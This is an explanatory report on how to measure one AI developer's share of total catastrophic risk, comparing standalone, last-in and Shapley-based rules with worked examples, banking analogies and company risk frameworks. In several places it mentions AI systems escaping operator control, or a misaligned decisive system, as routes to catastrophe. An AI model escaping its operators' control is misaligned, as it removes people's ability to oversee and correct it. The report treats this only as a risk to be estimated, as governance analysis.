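# Measuring one AI developer's share of the total risk of catastrophe

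## What is being measured, and for what purpose

A developer's share of AI risk is the part of the total risk of an AI-caused catastrophe that one company accounts for. The question of shares arises because several companies are building AI systems of similar power at the same time, and any of those systems could contribute to the same disaster, for example by helping a terrorist group make a biological weapon or by escaping its operators' control. Governments, critics and the companies themselves make judgements that depend on these shares, but they have no agreed way to measure them.

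Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds that the overall level of catastrophic risk depends on many developers. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promises to admit when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its "marginal contribution to overall ecosystem risk" is fairly limited. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects similar passages from two rivals. Google DeepMind expects its safety framework to protect society only if other organisations offer similar protection, and OpenAI takes account of "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what is already there. All of these statements can be true even when the total risk is very high. The blog post *marginal risk is bs* gives the example of ten companies that each add 1 percent in a month, and so add 10 percent between them. Each company could still correctly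 say that stopping alone would leave most of the danger in place.

### Aggregate risk, developers and shares

Aggregate risk is the probability that AI systems from any developer will cause a catastrophe within a stated period. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. Defining catastrophe in advance accounts for severity, so aggregate risk can be expressed as a single probability.

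A developer's share of the risk depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues report that laws in California and New York set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic reserves the term for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A company whose models help criminals shut down hospital networks could have a large share of the risk under the laws' definition and almost none under Anthropic's.

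The period and the unit of activity also matter. Koessler and colleagues note that American aviation limits failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year. A limit per plant-year also divides the total risk among operators, because every plant gets the same allowance and an operator with four plants gets four. AI has no customary unit. One could count risk by model, company, user or month of research, and each choice favours some parties over others.

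Here, a developer is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models and decides whether to release them. One reason to measure risk by developer, given by Koessler and colleagues, is that much of the risk could come from a small number of decisions by these companies, such as whether to start a large training run. Other parties also contribute to the risk. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assigned primary responsibility for most risks to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and comparatively little to the firms that supply computing infrastructure. They judged developers as a class, so the survey does not show how responsibility is divided among individual developers.

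A developer's share is the part of the aggregate risk that a stated rule assigns to it. The rule must be stated because reasonable rules give different answers. One rule takes the drop in aggregate risk if the developer disappeared and everyone else stayed (the last-in contribution). Another averages the risk the developer adds over every order in which the developers could have joined (the Shapley share). Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, had the same problem when dividing risk between causes instead of companies. Gan modelled three laboratories racing towards very advanced AI and asked how much of the extra danger, compared with a common speed limit, came from the contest for commercial leadership. Both answers Gan found are valid: over 90 percent if the contest is removed first, and 39 percent if the other cause, each laboratory's disregard for the hazard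 it imposes on the rest, is removed first.

Nobody can observe a developer's share of the risk directly, so people use a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for it. Koessler and colleagues call the computing power used in training "a very imperfect proxy" for a model's risk. They consider the model's capabilities a better proxy because computing power affects risk mostly through the capabilities it produces.

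This report concerns a developer's share of the risk before any catastrophe has happened, which is different from its share of the harm afterward. Suppose one company has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe this year and another has a 1 percent chance. The first company accounts for about three quarters of the risk. If the second company's model then causes a catastrophe alone, that company is responsible for all of the harm, but the earlier estimate may still have been right. So neither a clean record nor a single accident proves how large a company's share of the risk was.

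### What people want a share for

One use of the measurement is to judge whether a company's conduct is permissible, which matters to its directors and to engineers deciding whether to work there. The answer seems to depend on the difference the company makes to the risk, but the post *marginal risk is bs* disputes this with an analogy. In it, a laboratory works on dangerous viruses with such poor security that it has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering a second, equally careless laboratory would not make the first one's behaviour acceptable.

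Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, are also wary of companies excusing themselves by comparison with rivals, but they note that the argument is sometimes accepted in biosecurity. Where several laboratories already handle a virus, people may accept one more because it adds relatively little risk. However, such laboratories work under strict regulation, and AI companies do not. This difference seems to reconcile the two examples. A small addition is easier to accept when somebody is already limiting the total risk, so a company that rests its case on a small share has to address the total as well.

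A regulator might instead start from a tolerable total risk and divide it among companies. One such scheme comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. As Gan describes it in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), each frontier company would face a cap on the existential risk it may incur per month, for example 1 percent, with outside assessors as judges. Gan calculates that a hazard of 1 percent a month, kept up for a year, comes to a probability of about 11 percent. Three companies at the cap would together reach about 30 percent, and ten about 70 percent, if their hazards are independent. A cap per company therefore limits the total only if somebody also limits the number of companies. Dividing a total in this way requires the companies' shares to add up to the whole, which isn't necessary for judging one company's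 conduct.

Charges and liability should be based on the risk that a company's next step would add. In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the stakes of all of them. With three identical laboratories, each one takes into account only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, but keeps the full benefit of arriving earlier. Economists call the other two-thirds an externality, and their textbook remedy is a charge equal to it. A charge based on the company's average share of risk would also cover models it released years ago, which it can no longer change.

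Liability is assigned after the harm, and the very worst outcomes would leave no court to assign it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) restates a proposal to make developers' liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents strict (no proof of fault needed), limited in amount, and exclusive (only the developer is liable). This could settle who pays when one developer's system causes the accident, but it would not by itself settle how two developers should divide the payment.

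Another purpose is to criticize companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies on their safety practices and recommends improvements. For instance, it urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. These grades measure how carefully a company behaves, regardless of its size, so a careless start-up can deserve a worse grade than a careful large company and still account for less of the total risk.

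A measure that suits one of these purposes may not suit another. Koessler and colleagues make this point about thresholds in AI regulation. They would use computing power as a first filter, because a regulator can measure it early and cheaply. Capabilities would then trigger extra safety measures. Direct estimates of risk would be the ideal basis for a decision, but they are still too unreliable to settle one. The same applies to shares of risk. A tax authority needs a number it can check, even if it is crude. The engineer deciding whether to resign needs to know how the company's choices change the risk, and may have to settle for a guess.

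### The main developers in late 2026

Even the number of companies is unsettled. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten firms in the United States building frontier systems, meaning those with the highest level of general capability any developer has reached. Williams and colleagues found thirteen organisations worldwide that had published a safety framework by October 2025, including Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and the Shanghai AI Lab. Gan's model has three laboratories. An equal split, which ignores differences in what the companies do, would give each a third of the risk on the smallest count and about 8 percent on the largest.

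Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks computing power, covers five American developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. The first three make the strongest publicly available models and are mainly closed developers. Their customers use the best models through an app or a paid connection and never hold the weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. OpenAI and Anthropic are independent companies that rent most of their chips from cloud firms. Google DeepMind is part of Google, which also rents out chips, so much of Google's computing power is not available to its own laboratory, and some of it goes to rivals.

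Meta Superintelligence Labs is part of Meta, which became a major open-weight developer by publishing its Llama models. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes the Grok models and belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Both are followers, though Epoch AI places them among the five developers with the most computing power.

Epoch AI's first release omits the leading Chinese laboratories because its researchers are more familiar with American firms. Epoch AI still describes such laboratories as globally competitive with fewer resources. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are specialist AI companies, while the Qwen models come from a team inside the technology group Alibaba. All three developers have published the weights of capable models and are close behind the leaders. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia also train models, but their role as suppliers of computing power matters at least as much. In September 2026, Nvidia and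 five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan lists the others as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

### Six candidate quantities

People arguing about an AI developer's share of the risk refer to six factors. Computing power is the capacity of the chips the developer uses to do research, train models and run them. Deployment reach is how many people and organisations use its models, and how heavily. Position at the frontier is whether it reaches new levels of capability first or some months later. Marginal risk is the danger its models add to a world that already contains its rivals' models. Safety practices are the measures that make a model of given capability less likely to do harm. Open-weight release is the publication of a model's weights, after which anyone can run and alter the model and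 the developer cannot withdraw it.

A hypothetical case shows how much these can differ. It compares a small company that publishes its model weights with a large one that does not. The unit of computing power is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Quantity | Small open-weight developer | Large closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 20,000 H100-equivalents | 2 million H100-equivalents |
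| Deployment reach | 1 million known users | 500 million users |
| Position at the frontier | Six months behind | At the frontier |
| Marginal risk | Offers would-be attackers a model without filters | Offers everyone abilities found nowhere else |
| Safety practices | Filters that a user can remove | Filters that stop 99 of 100 dangerous attempts |
| Weights | Published | Kept private |

The large company's share is 99 percent or more if measured by computing power or users, but zero if measured by published weights. One can get closer to measuring the risk itself by borrowing the method of Anterola and colleagues, who estimate the expected harm from misuse by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that each succeeds, and the harm done by a success.

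Suppose that 100 people a year try to use the large company's model for a biological attack and that the filters stop 99 of them. The one who gets through has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the yearly risk is 0.01 percent. Only 20 people try with the small company's model, and because it is weaker, each has half the chance, 1 in 20,000. But nothing stops them, so the yearly risk is 0.1 percent. The small company therefore accounts for about 91 percent of the two companies' combined risk from biological attacks.

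Anterola and colleagues allow for this effect with a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. They set it at 1 for ordinary public access and let it rise above 1 for open weights, which users can copy, retrain and strip of protections. A multiplier above 1 for open weights is plausible, but its size is much less certain because the values are the researchers' own illustrative assumptions. They acknowledge that the evidence is weakest for this part of their model.

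A second route to catastrophe is that a very capable system escapes control. In this example, that risk is 0.5 percent a year for the large company, which is building the most advanced system, and 0.05 percent for the small one. Adding it to the misuse risk brings the totals to 0.51 and 0.15 percent, and the large company's share rises back to 77 percent. A ban on publishing weights would remove most of the misuse risk but leave the larger risk, loss of control, unchanged. A levy on computing power would do little about misuse, because the small company, which accounts for nine tenths of the misuse risk, would pay only 1 percent of the levy.

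## Three ways to define a share of a joint risk

Adding the small company's 0.15 percent to the large company's 0.51 percent gives a good estimate of their combined risk if the two companies' accidents are unrelated, because both numbers are small. Addition fails when the risks are large, because it counts a catastrophe twice if either company would have caused it. It also fails when a single flaw in the technology could make every company's system dangerous at once. The companies' risks then overlap, and each company's share depends on how the overlap is assigned.

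### The three rules

All three rules use the same function, v. For any group of developers S, v(S) is the probability of a catastrophe in a world where only those developers exist. If nobody builds AI, v is zero. The aggregate risk is v(N), where N is the group of all developers.

A developer's standalone risk is the risk it would pose if it were the only one:

standalone risk of i = v({i})

Its last-in contribution, the fall in aggregate risk if it alone disappeared, is:

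last-in contribution of i = v(N) − v(N without i)

Its Shapley share averages what it adds over every order of arrival, a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from joint work. With n developers there are n! possible orders (six for three developers):

Shapley share of i = (1/n!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)]

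*The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) gives an example with three parties, A, B and C. Each produces 4 units alone. A and B together produce 9, A and C produce 10, B and C produce 11, and all three produce 15. The units can be read as percentage points of risk, and the parties as companies that make one another more dangerous, for instance by racing. Their standalone risks sum to 12, which leaves 3 of the 15 points unassigned. The last-in contributions are 4 for A, 5 for B and 6 for C. A's Shapley share is 4.5, the average of what A adds alone (4), when joining one other company (5 or 6, so 5.5 on average) and when joining both (4). The same method gives B 5 and C 5.5.

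In this example the last-in contributions also happen to sum to 15, but they usually don't sum to the total. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives one case where the sum is too high and one where it is too low. In the first, Alice and Bob each donate $1,000 to a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. The project fails if either donation is missing, so each donor has a last-in contribution of 15, and the two sum to twice the benefit. In the second, Newton and Leibniz invent calculus at about the same time. If either man had been absent, the other would still have invented it, so each has a last-in contribution of zero. Shapley shares give each donor 7.5 units and each mathematician half the benefit of calculus.

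Shapley shares always sum to the total risk. In any order of arrival, the developers' successive additions sum to v(N), so their averages over all orders do too. All three rules give equal shares to two developers with the same effect on every group, because the numbers in each formula are the same for both. The rules differ in whether the shares sum to the total risk, and in what happens to the shares when a company changes its legal structure.

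### Three developers and one decisive system

The post *marginal risk is bs* roughly estimated that the risk added by one frontier developer should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, because there are three to ten such developers, depending on how one counts. A commenter replied with a counterexample in which three developers each have an 80 percent chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. If the first such system is aligned, meaning its goals are safe for people, it prevents dangerous systems from arising later. If it isn't, everyone dies. Each developer fails at alignment 90 percent of the time.

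With one developer, the risk is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. With two, the chance that at least one builds the system is 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent, so the risk is 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4 percent. With three, the chance that at least one builds it is 99.2 percent, and the risk is 89.28 percent.

Removing one of the three companies therefore lowers the risk by only 2.88 points, about one thirty-first of the total. Each company can truthfully report that figure, but the three figures sum to 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of risk unreported. Adding the standalone risks overcounts instead, since three times 72 percent is 216 percent.

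For the Shapley shares, the first developer to arrive adds 72 points, the second adds 14.4 and the last adds 2.88. Each developer is equally likely to arrive first, second or last, so each one's share is the average, 29.76 points, which is a third of the total. The post's rough estimate is therefore correct for Shapley shares but badly wrong for last-in contributions. Its author accepted the correction and added that the estimate is more accurate when the risks are smaller.

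### Independent risks and shared causes

Suppose instead that three developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and that their accidents are independent. The aggregate risk is 1 − 0.99³, or 2.97 percent. Each developer's standalone risk is 1 percentage point, its last-in contribution is 0.98 and its Shapley share is 0.99. The choice of rule makes little difference here because the chance that two developers would both cause a catastrophe is tiny.

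Now suppose the three risks have one cause. All three companies use the same method, which has a 1 percent chance of producing uncontrollable systems. If it does, any one company is enough to cause the catastrophe. Otherwise, all three are safe. The aggregate risk is 1 percent whether one company exists or three. Each company still has a standalone risk of 1 point, but its last-in contribution is zero because the other two would have caused the same catastrophe without it. Each company's Shapley share is a third of a point.

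Reality probably lies between these cases. If half of each company's 1 percent comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, removing one company eliminates only the half from its own mistakes.

| Three identical developers | Aggregate risk (%) | Standalone risk, each | Last-in contribution, each | Shapley share, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of building, 90% chance of misalignment | 89.28 | 72 | 2.88 | 29.76 |
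| Independent risks of 1% | 2.97 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Half from a shared flaw, half from own mistakes | 1.99 | 1 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| One shared cause | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

In the reader's example, the risks overlap because each company is so likely to build the system that the others hardly matter, which philosophers call overdetermination. In the example of the shared flaw, the risk is small, but it would materialize at every company or at none. This second kind of overlap is harder to notice, because a company with a 1 percent risk might wrongly expect addition to work when most of that risk comes from a technique its rivals also use. *marginal risk is bs* concedes in a footnote that AI developers' risks are correlated for this reason.

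Sempere describes a similar case that involves AI. Ten people each reproduce GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and make their copies freely available. The first copy does all the damage. Each person's last-in contribution is zero, since the other nine would have released the model anyway, while each person's Shapley share is a tenth of the damage. Because the last-in contributions add up to zero, they can't be used to divide the damage among the ten people. They may still be the right measure for advising the tenth person, who can't prevent any damage by holding back.

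### What happens when a company splits in two

If either of two firms is enough to cause a certain catastrophe, each has a Shapley share of one half. Suppose one of them then splits into two subsidiaries, each still enough on its own. Each of the three firms now has a share of one third, so the owner of the subsidiaries has two thirds. The other firm's share has fallen from one half to one third, even though its behavior hasn't changed and the catastrophe is no more likely than before.

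*False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) proves a limit on this effect. It studies votes in which each player has a weight and a proposal passes if its supporters' combined weight reaches a quota. In a game with n players, a player that splits in two can multiply its Shapley share by at most 2n/(n + 1). For two players the limit is 4/3, which is the increase from a half to two thirds.

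Splitting can also reduce a Shapley share. In examples from Aziz and colleagues, three players each have a weight of 2 and a third of the power. One of them then splits into two players of weight 1. If the quota is 6, every player's support is necessary, and the split raises the owner's share from a third to a half. The split cuts the share to a sixth if the quota is 5 and leaves it unchanged if the quota is 4. Whether a company gains or loses by splitting therefore depends on how many parties it takes to do the harm.

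Last-in contributions are even easier to manipulate. If a company is the only source of the risk, its last-in contribution is the whole risk. If it splits into two subsidiaries, each able to cause the harm on its own, both have a last-in contribution of zero. By contrast, the split doubles the owner's total standalone risk.

These cases are extreme because each half is as dangerous as the original company. A milder split can leave the total risk unchanged. In the reader's example, if one of the three developers divides into two teams that each have a 55.3 percent chance of building the decisive system, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is still 80 percent, and the aggregate risk stays at 89.28 percent. But the two teams' last-in contributions sum to 1.78 points, down from 2.88 for the undivided company, while their Shapley shares sum to 34.16, up from 29.76. A company would want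 to split if regulators charged for last-in contributions and to stay whole if they charged for Shapley shares.

Regulators could prevent this by treating everything under one owner's control as a single developer. They would still have to decide which other parties to count. Sempere imagines an Indian state that vaccinates 30 percent of its 10 million people, and a charity whose reminders raise the figure to 35 percent. If the government counts as one party, the charity's Shapley share is 250,000 vaccinations, half the increase. If the government counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000.

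The same problem arises with the suppliers of AI companies. An example is a case where three developers all depend on one chip maker, and any one of these developers would be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the chip maker is treated as part of the background, each developer has a third of the risk. If it counts as a party, it has three quarters and each developer has a twelfth. Sempere finds the same split between an organisation with one vacancy and three equally good applicants. So a developer could cut its Shapley share without reducing the total risk, by persuading others to count its suppliers as parties.

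### Degree of responsibility

Some measures of responsibility do not divide a total. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so each supporter has a degree of 1.

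These degrees sum to 11/6 in the first election and to 6 in the second. Each of the winner's supporters would have a Shapley share of 1/11 in the first and 1/6 in the second. A regulator therefore can't use the degree of responsibility to divide a charge, but it shows how close each party came to being decisive. Unlike the last-in contribution, it doesn't drop to zero when a second party would have done the same. A developer has a degree of 1/2 if it is one of two sufficient causes, and 1/10 if it is one of ten.

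When any one party can cause the harm alone, degrees of responsibility and Shapley shares are equal. Suppose that, in the reader's example, alignment fails either for every developer or for none. If m developers build the system and alignment fails, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/m. A developer's average degree over all possible cases, including those in which it builds nothing, is 0.2976, the same as its Shapley share.

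Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, responsibility also depends on whose action takes effect first. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, Billy has no responsibility, even though his rock would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1 or 1/2, depending on whether one is willing to consider a case in which Billy throws and misses. Similarly, if the first powerful AI system decides the outcome, the developer that finished second has no responsibility for the resulting catastrophe, however dangerous its own project was.

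Before the event, nobody knows who will be first. Chockler and Halpern define a degree of blame for this situation, which is the expected degree of responsibility given what the agent believed, or should have believed, when it acted. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and none of them knows which. Before they fire, each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10. Afterwards, the one who had the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have zero. A developer's share of future risk is like the marksmen's degree of blame, because it is also assigned before the event.

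A party's share of the blame can still differ from its share of the risk. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake where all the fish will die if at least 10 people overfish. Each fisherman is nearly sure that 10 others will overfish, so each one's own effect is close to zero, and all the fish die. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore first assess the group's blame from how much the fishermen could have lowered the risk by coordinating. They reduce that blame if coordination would have been difficult, then use Shapley's formula to divide it among the fishermen. If the fishermen had no common language, each deserves little blame, even though all the fish still die. For AI developers, this means that evidence about whether the companies could have agreed to slow down affects how much to blame them but not their shares of the risk.

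### How economists divide the risk of a banking crisis

Economists have applied Shapley shares to a similar problem, each bank's contribution to the risk of a financial crisis. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis worked on it at the Bank for International Settlements after the 2008 crisis. They measure the risk of a group of banks by its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.2 percent of cases. A bank's losses depend on its size, its probability of default and its exposure to shocks that affect all banks. They calculate the expected shortfall for every possible group and average what each bank adds.

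Tarashev and colleagues applied this to 20 large international institutions, using data from the end of 2007. The largest institution contributed the most risk, but the fourth-largest contributor was among the smallest and the least exposed to common shocks. It ranked so high because it was comparatively likely to default. Size, likelihood of default and exposure to common shocks were each unsatisfactory as a sole proxy for an institution's contribution. Computing power alone may likewise be a poor measure of an AI developer's share of risk.

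Size did have a large effect in their invented examples. In a system of 3 big banks and 25 small ones, a big bank was between five and six times the size of a small one but contributed about 18 times as much risk. *Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016) later proved that, other things being equal, a bank's share of the risk grows more than proportionally with its size.

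This result need not hold for AI, because banking losses accumulate. Two failed banks do more damage than one, and big banks are especially likely to be involved in the worst cases. Common exposure raises a bank's share for the same reason. When Tarashev and colleagues raised the exposure of 10 of 20 banks from below the others' level to above it, those banks' combined share rose from 44 to about 60 percent. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, a second dangerous system can't make the loss larger, so a shared flaw leaves the companies with less risk to divide than separate flaws would. For catastrophes that can happen more than once, such as attacks that each kill a few hundred people, banking is the better guide.

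*Allocating Systemic Risk to Individual Institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) distinguishes a bank's contribution to a crisis from its participation in one. Its example has five small banks, each with 7 percent of the system, and five big ones with 13 percent each. The measure of risk is the loss that the system exceeds only once in a thousand cases. When the banks' failures are only weakly linked, a loss of that size means that two big banks have failed, so the small banks' share by participation is zero. But the risk would be half as large without the small banks, and their share by contribution is 34 percent. When the links are stronger, the loss corresponds to the failure of four small banks, so the small banks' share is 100 percent by participation and 28 percent by contribution.

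Tarashev and colleagues recommend participation for setting insurance premiums, because an insurer pays for the losses of the banks that fail. They recommend contribution for rules meant to reduce the risk of a crisis. A forecast of which AI company is most likely to cause a catastrophe measures participation. It would leave out a company that is unlikely to cause one itself but pushes its rivals to hurry.

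Shapley shares require a lot of information. The economists who applied them to banks could estimate default probabilities and common exposures from share prices, but no market gives the probability that an AI developer will lose control of its system. The calculation also needs v(S) for every possible group of developers. Three developers form 8 groups, including the empty one, and 13 form 8,192. For nearly all of these groups, v(S) is the risk in a world that nobody has observed. An analyst could simplify by assuming that the risks are independent, but that would leave out the overlap that makes the choice of rule important.

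AI researchers have used Shapley's formula on an easier problem. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides the increase in risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks among the factors in each risk model. None of the four main factors was clearly the main cause of the increase across the models. This calculation needs only one model of an attack, in which the analyst can change one factor at a time. Dividing the risk among companies would require a model of how each company would behave without the others.

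### The orders that never happened

Critics of Shapley shares object that most of the orders in the average never happened, since developers entered the field in only one order, and that some could not have happened. For example, a company that depends on a rival's published methods could not have entered first, but with three developers it comes first in a third of the orders.

Garratt, Webber and Willison (2012) make this objection about bank failures in *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*. They write that the assumption that all orders are equally likely is "not true in practice". If two banks hold the same assets, the one with more capital should not fail first. They therefore consider many possible shocks to asset prices and work out the order in which the banks would fail under each one. In each order, one bank's failure pushes the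 total past the threshold for a crisis. A bank's share is the proportion of shocks in which its failure does this, and the shares still sum to one.

One could do the same for AI developers. Suppose developer A in the reader's example was certain to enter first, and B and C were equally likely to come next. A's share would be 72 points, and B and C would have 8.64 each. The total is still 89.28, but A's share is now much larger than the others' only because A started first, even though all three companies have the same chance of causing the catastrophe.

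Defenders of the equal weights can reply that the orders are only a way to calculate the shares. Friedenberg and Halpern set three conditions for dividing blame, none of which involves an order of arrival. The shares must sum to the group's total. Renaming the parties must not change their shares. And if a party adds at least as much to every group in one situation as it does in another, its share in the first must be at least as large as its share in the second. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Young's 1985 proof that only Shapley's formula meets all three conditions.

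With two developers, the formula simplifies to each developer's standalone risk minus half of the overlap. Two developers from the reader's example each have a standalone risk of 72 points, and their joint risk is 86.4, so the overlap is 57.6 points. Subtracting half of that from 72 gives each developer a share of 43.2 points. Tarashev and colleagues describe the general version as a fairness property, under which any two institutions split equally the risk that comes from both being present.

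Including an impossible order does not necessarily distort the result. Suppose A alone would create a risk of 10 percent, B alone would create none because it copies A's methods, and together they create 12 percent. If A comes first, it adds 10 points and B adds 2. If B comes first, it adds nothing and A adds all 12. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley shares of 11 points for A and 1 for B. The values v(S) already reflect B's dependence on A, so including the order in which B comes first does not make B look like an independent source of danger.

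Ignoring the real order also removes an incentive to wait. If the order counted, Alice in Sempere's example could hold back her donation until Bob had paid and then claim all 15 units for herself. With harms, a developer could likewise join a dangerous field last and claim to have added almost nothing because the danger was already there.

These replies seem to answer the charge that Shapley shares rest on invented history, but they don't show that everyone must accept the three conditions. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher David Cooper's comparison of group responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which nobody can divide among the ingredients. Someone who agrees with Cooper would reject the condition that the shares sum to the total. Courts sometimes set that condition aside too. Under joint and several liability, an injured person can recover the full damages from any one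 defendant. But the defendant who pays may then try to recover part of the money from the others, and somebody then has to work out the shares.

Other rules relax different conditions. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proposes a rule that never blames agents too much, whereas last-in contributions can, but the rule doesn't always assign all the blame. Sempere's *Shapley values II* (2020) outlines an impossibility theorem under which every way of attributing value gives up something desirable.

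Choosing the option with the largest Shapley share can be a mistake. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards a joint project and can't get it back. Alice can spend her own $1,000 on completing that project, which would produce 15 units, or on another project that would produce 10. Her Shapley share would be 7.5 units in the joint project and 10 in the other, so if she maximised her share, she would choose the other project and the world would get 5 fewer units. The remedy is to treat Bob's payment as part of the existing situation rather than as another party's move, which makes Alice's contribution to the joint project the full 15 units.

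An AI developer can treat a rival's model in the same way once anyone can download it, because nothing the developer does will remove it. A rival's plans for next year are different, since they may depend on what the developer decides.

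## Added risk compared with other developers' models

Companies rarely calculate their share of the total risk. Many instead estimate a new model's marginal risk, which is the risk with the model minus the risk in a baseline situation without it. Williams and colleagues consider this sensible in general, partly because a difference is easier to measure than a total. Catastrophes are too rare to yield a reliable absolute probability, but a test can show whether people with a new model get further with a dangerous task than people without it. The result depends on the baseline, though, and companies choose different ones.

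### The choice of baseline

Older safety-critical industries usually use fixed criteria and a stable baseline to judge the risk that remains after precautions. AI companies have no shared baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists four that they use: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and competitors' models. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, use a simpler division into two. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed companies' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently state which one they meant.

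In a hypothetical example, the probability of a biological catastrophe will be 0.60 percent a year once a developer releases its model, Cedar 4.

| Baseline | Yearly risk in the baseline (%) | Risk that Cedar 4 adds (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Only the models of 2023 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| The world when the company's last model, Cedar 3, was the most capable | 0.40 | 0.20 |
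| Today's world, with a rival's similar model already on sale | 0.55 | 0.05 |

The measured risk falls by nine tenths from the top row to the bottom one, although the model, its safeguards and the 0.60 percent stay the same. All four figures are correct. The bottom row gives the effect of cancelling the release, which is Cedar 4's last-in contribution. The top row gives the effect of all modern AI, including Cedar 4, and so attributes the risk from every earlier model to Cedar 4. If the rival had used the same baseline a month ago, it would have reported 0.45 points. The two developers' figures would then add up to 0.95 points, nearly twice the risk AI has added.

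A company can use different baselines for different decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that help create new chemical or biological weapons. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise (for example, in a world with only the best models of 2023) require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic considers rivals' current models later, when it decides whether to go ahead. This division seems reasonable, because the fixed baseline shows whether AI has become dangerous, while comparing with rivals' current models shows what a single company can still do about it.

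The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a trade-off between a fixed historical standard and a moving baseline in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). A fixed standard is consistent, but it could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. A moving baseline lets the developer respond to what others do, but it may allow "risk creep", a gradual rise in risk that no single decision reveals. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises companies to distinguish minimal from substantial increases in risk by comparing them with "appropriate base cases". That advice is sound, but companies disagree about which base case is appropriate.

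Other industries also measure risk against what already exists. Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A railway that follows this rule can maintain its level of safety or improve it. A post-AI baseline instead compares a new model with the most dangerous model available, so the new model can be more dangerous than nearly everything on the market and still add little risk.

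### The GovAI study

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that in October 2025, at least six of the thirteen published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the marginal risk a company's models add compared with those of its rivals. The six frameworks came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The six references vary widely in strength. Amazon asks whether a model helps attackers more than "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which might not include rivals' models. Microsoft's comparison does include open-weight models, but its framework does not mention lowering safeguards in response. Google DeepMind may protect a model less strictly against theft if public models with similar capabilities have weaker security. In February 2025 it also wrote that its adoption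 of safety protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it removed that line in September. Anthropic and OpenAI had the most explicit clauses and were the only two to justify them in detail.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a company can apparently take open models into account when it decides how well to secure its own. Williams and colleagues found it less clear whether a company can also consider them when choosing safety measures, such as filters against dangerous requests.

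### What a company must establish before it weakens safeguards

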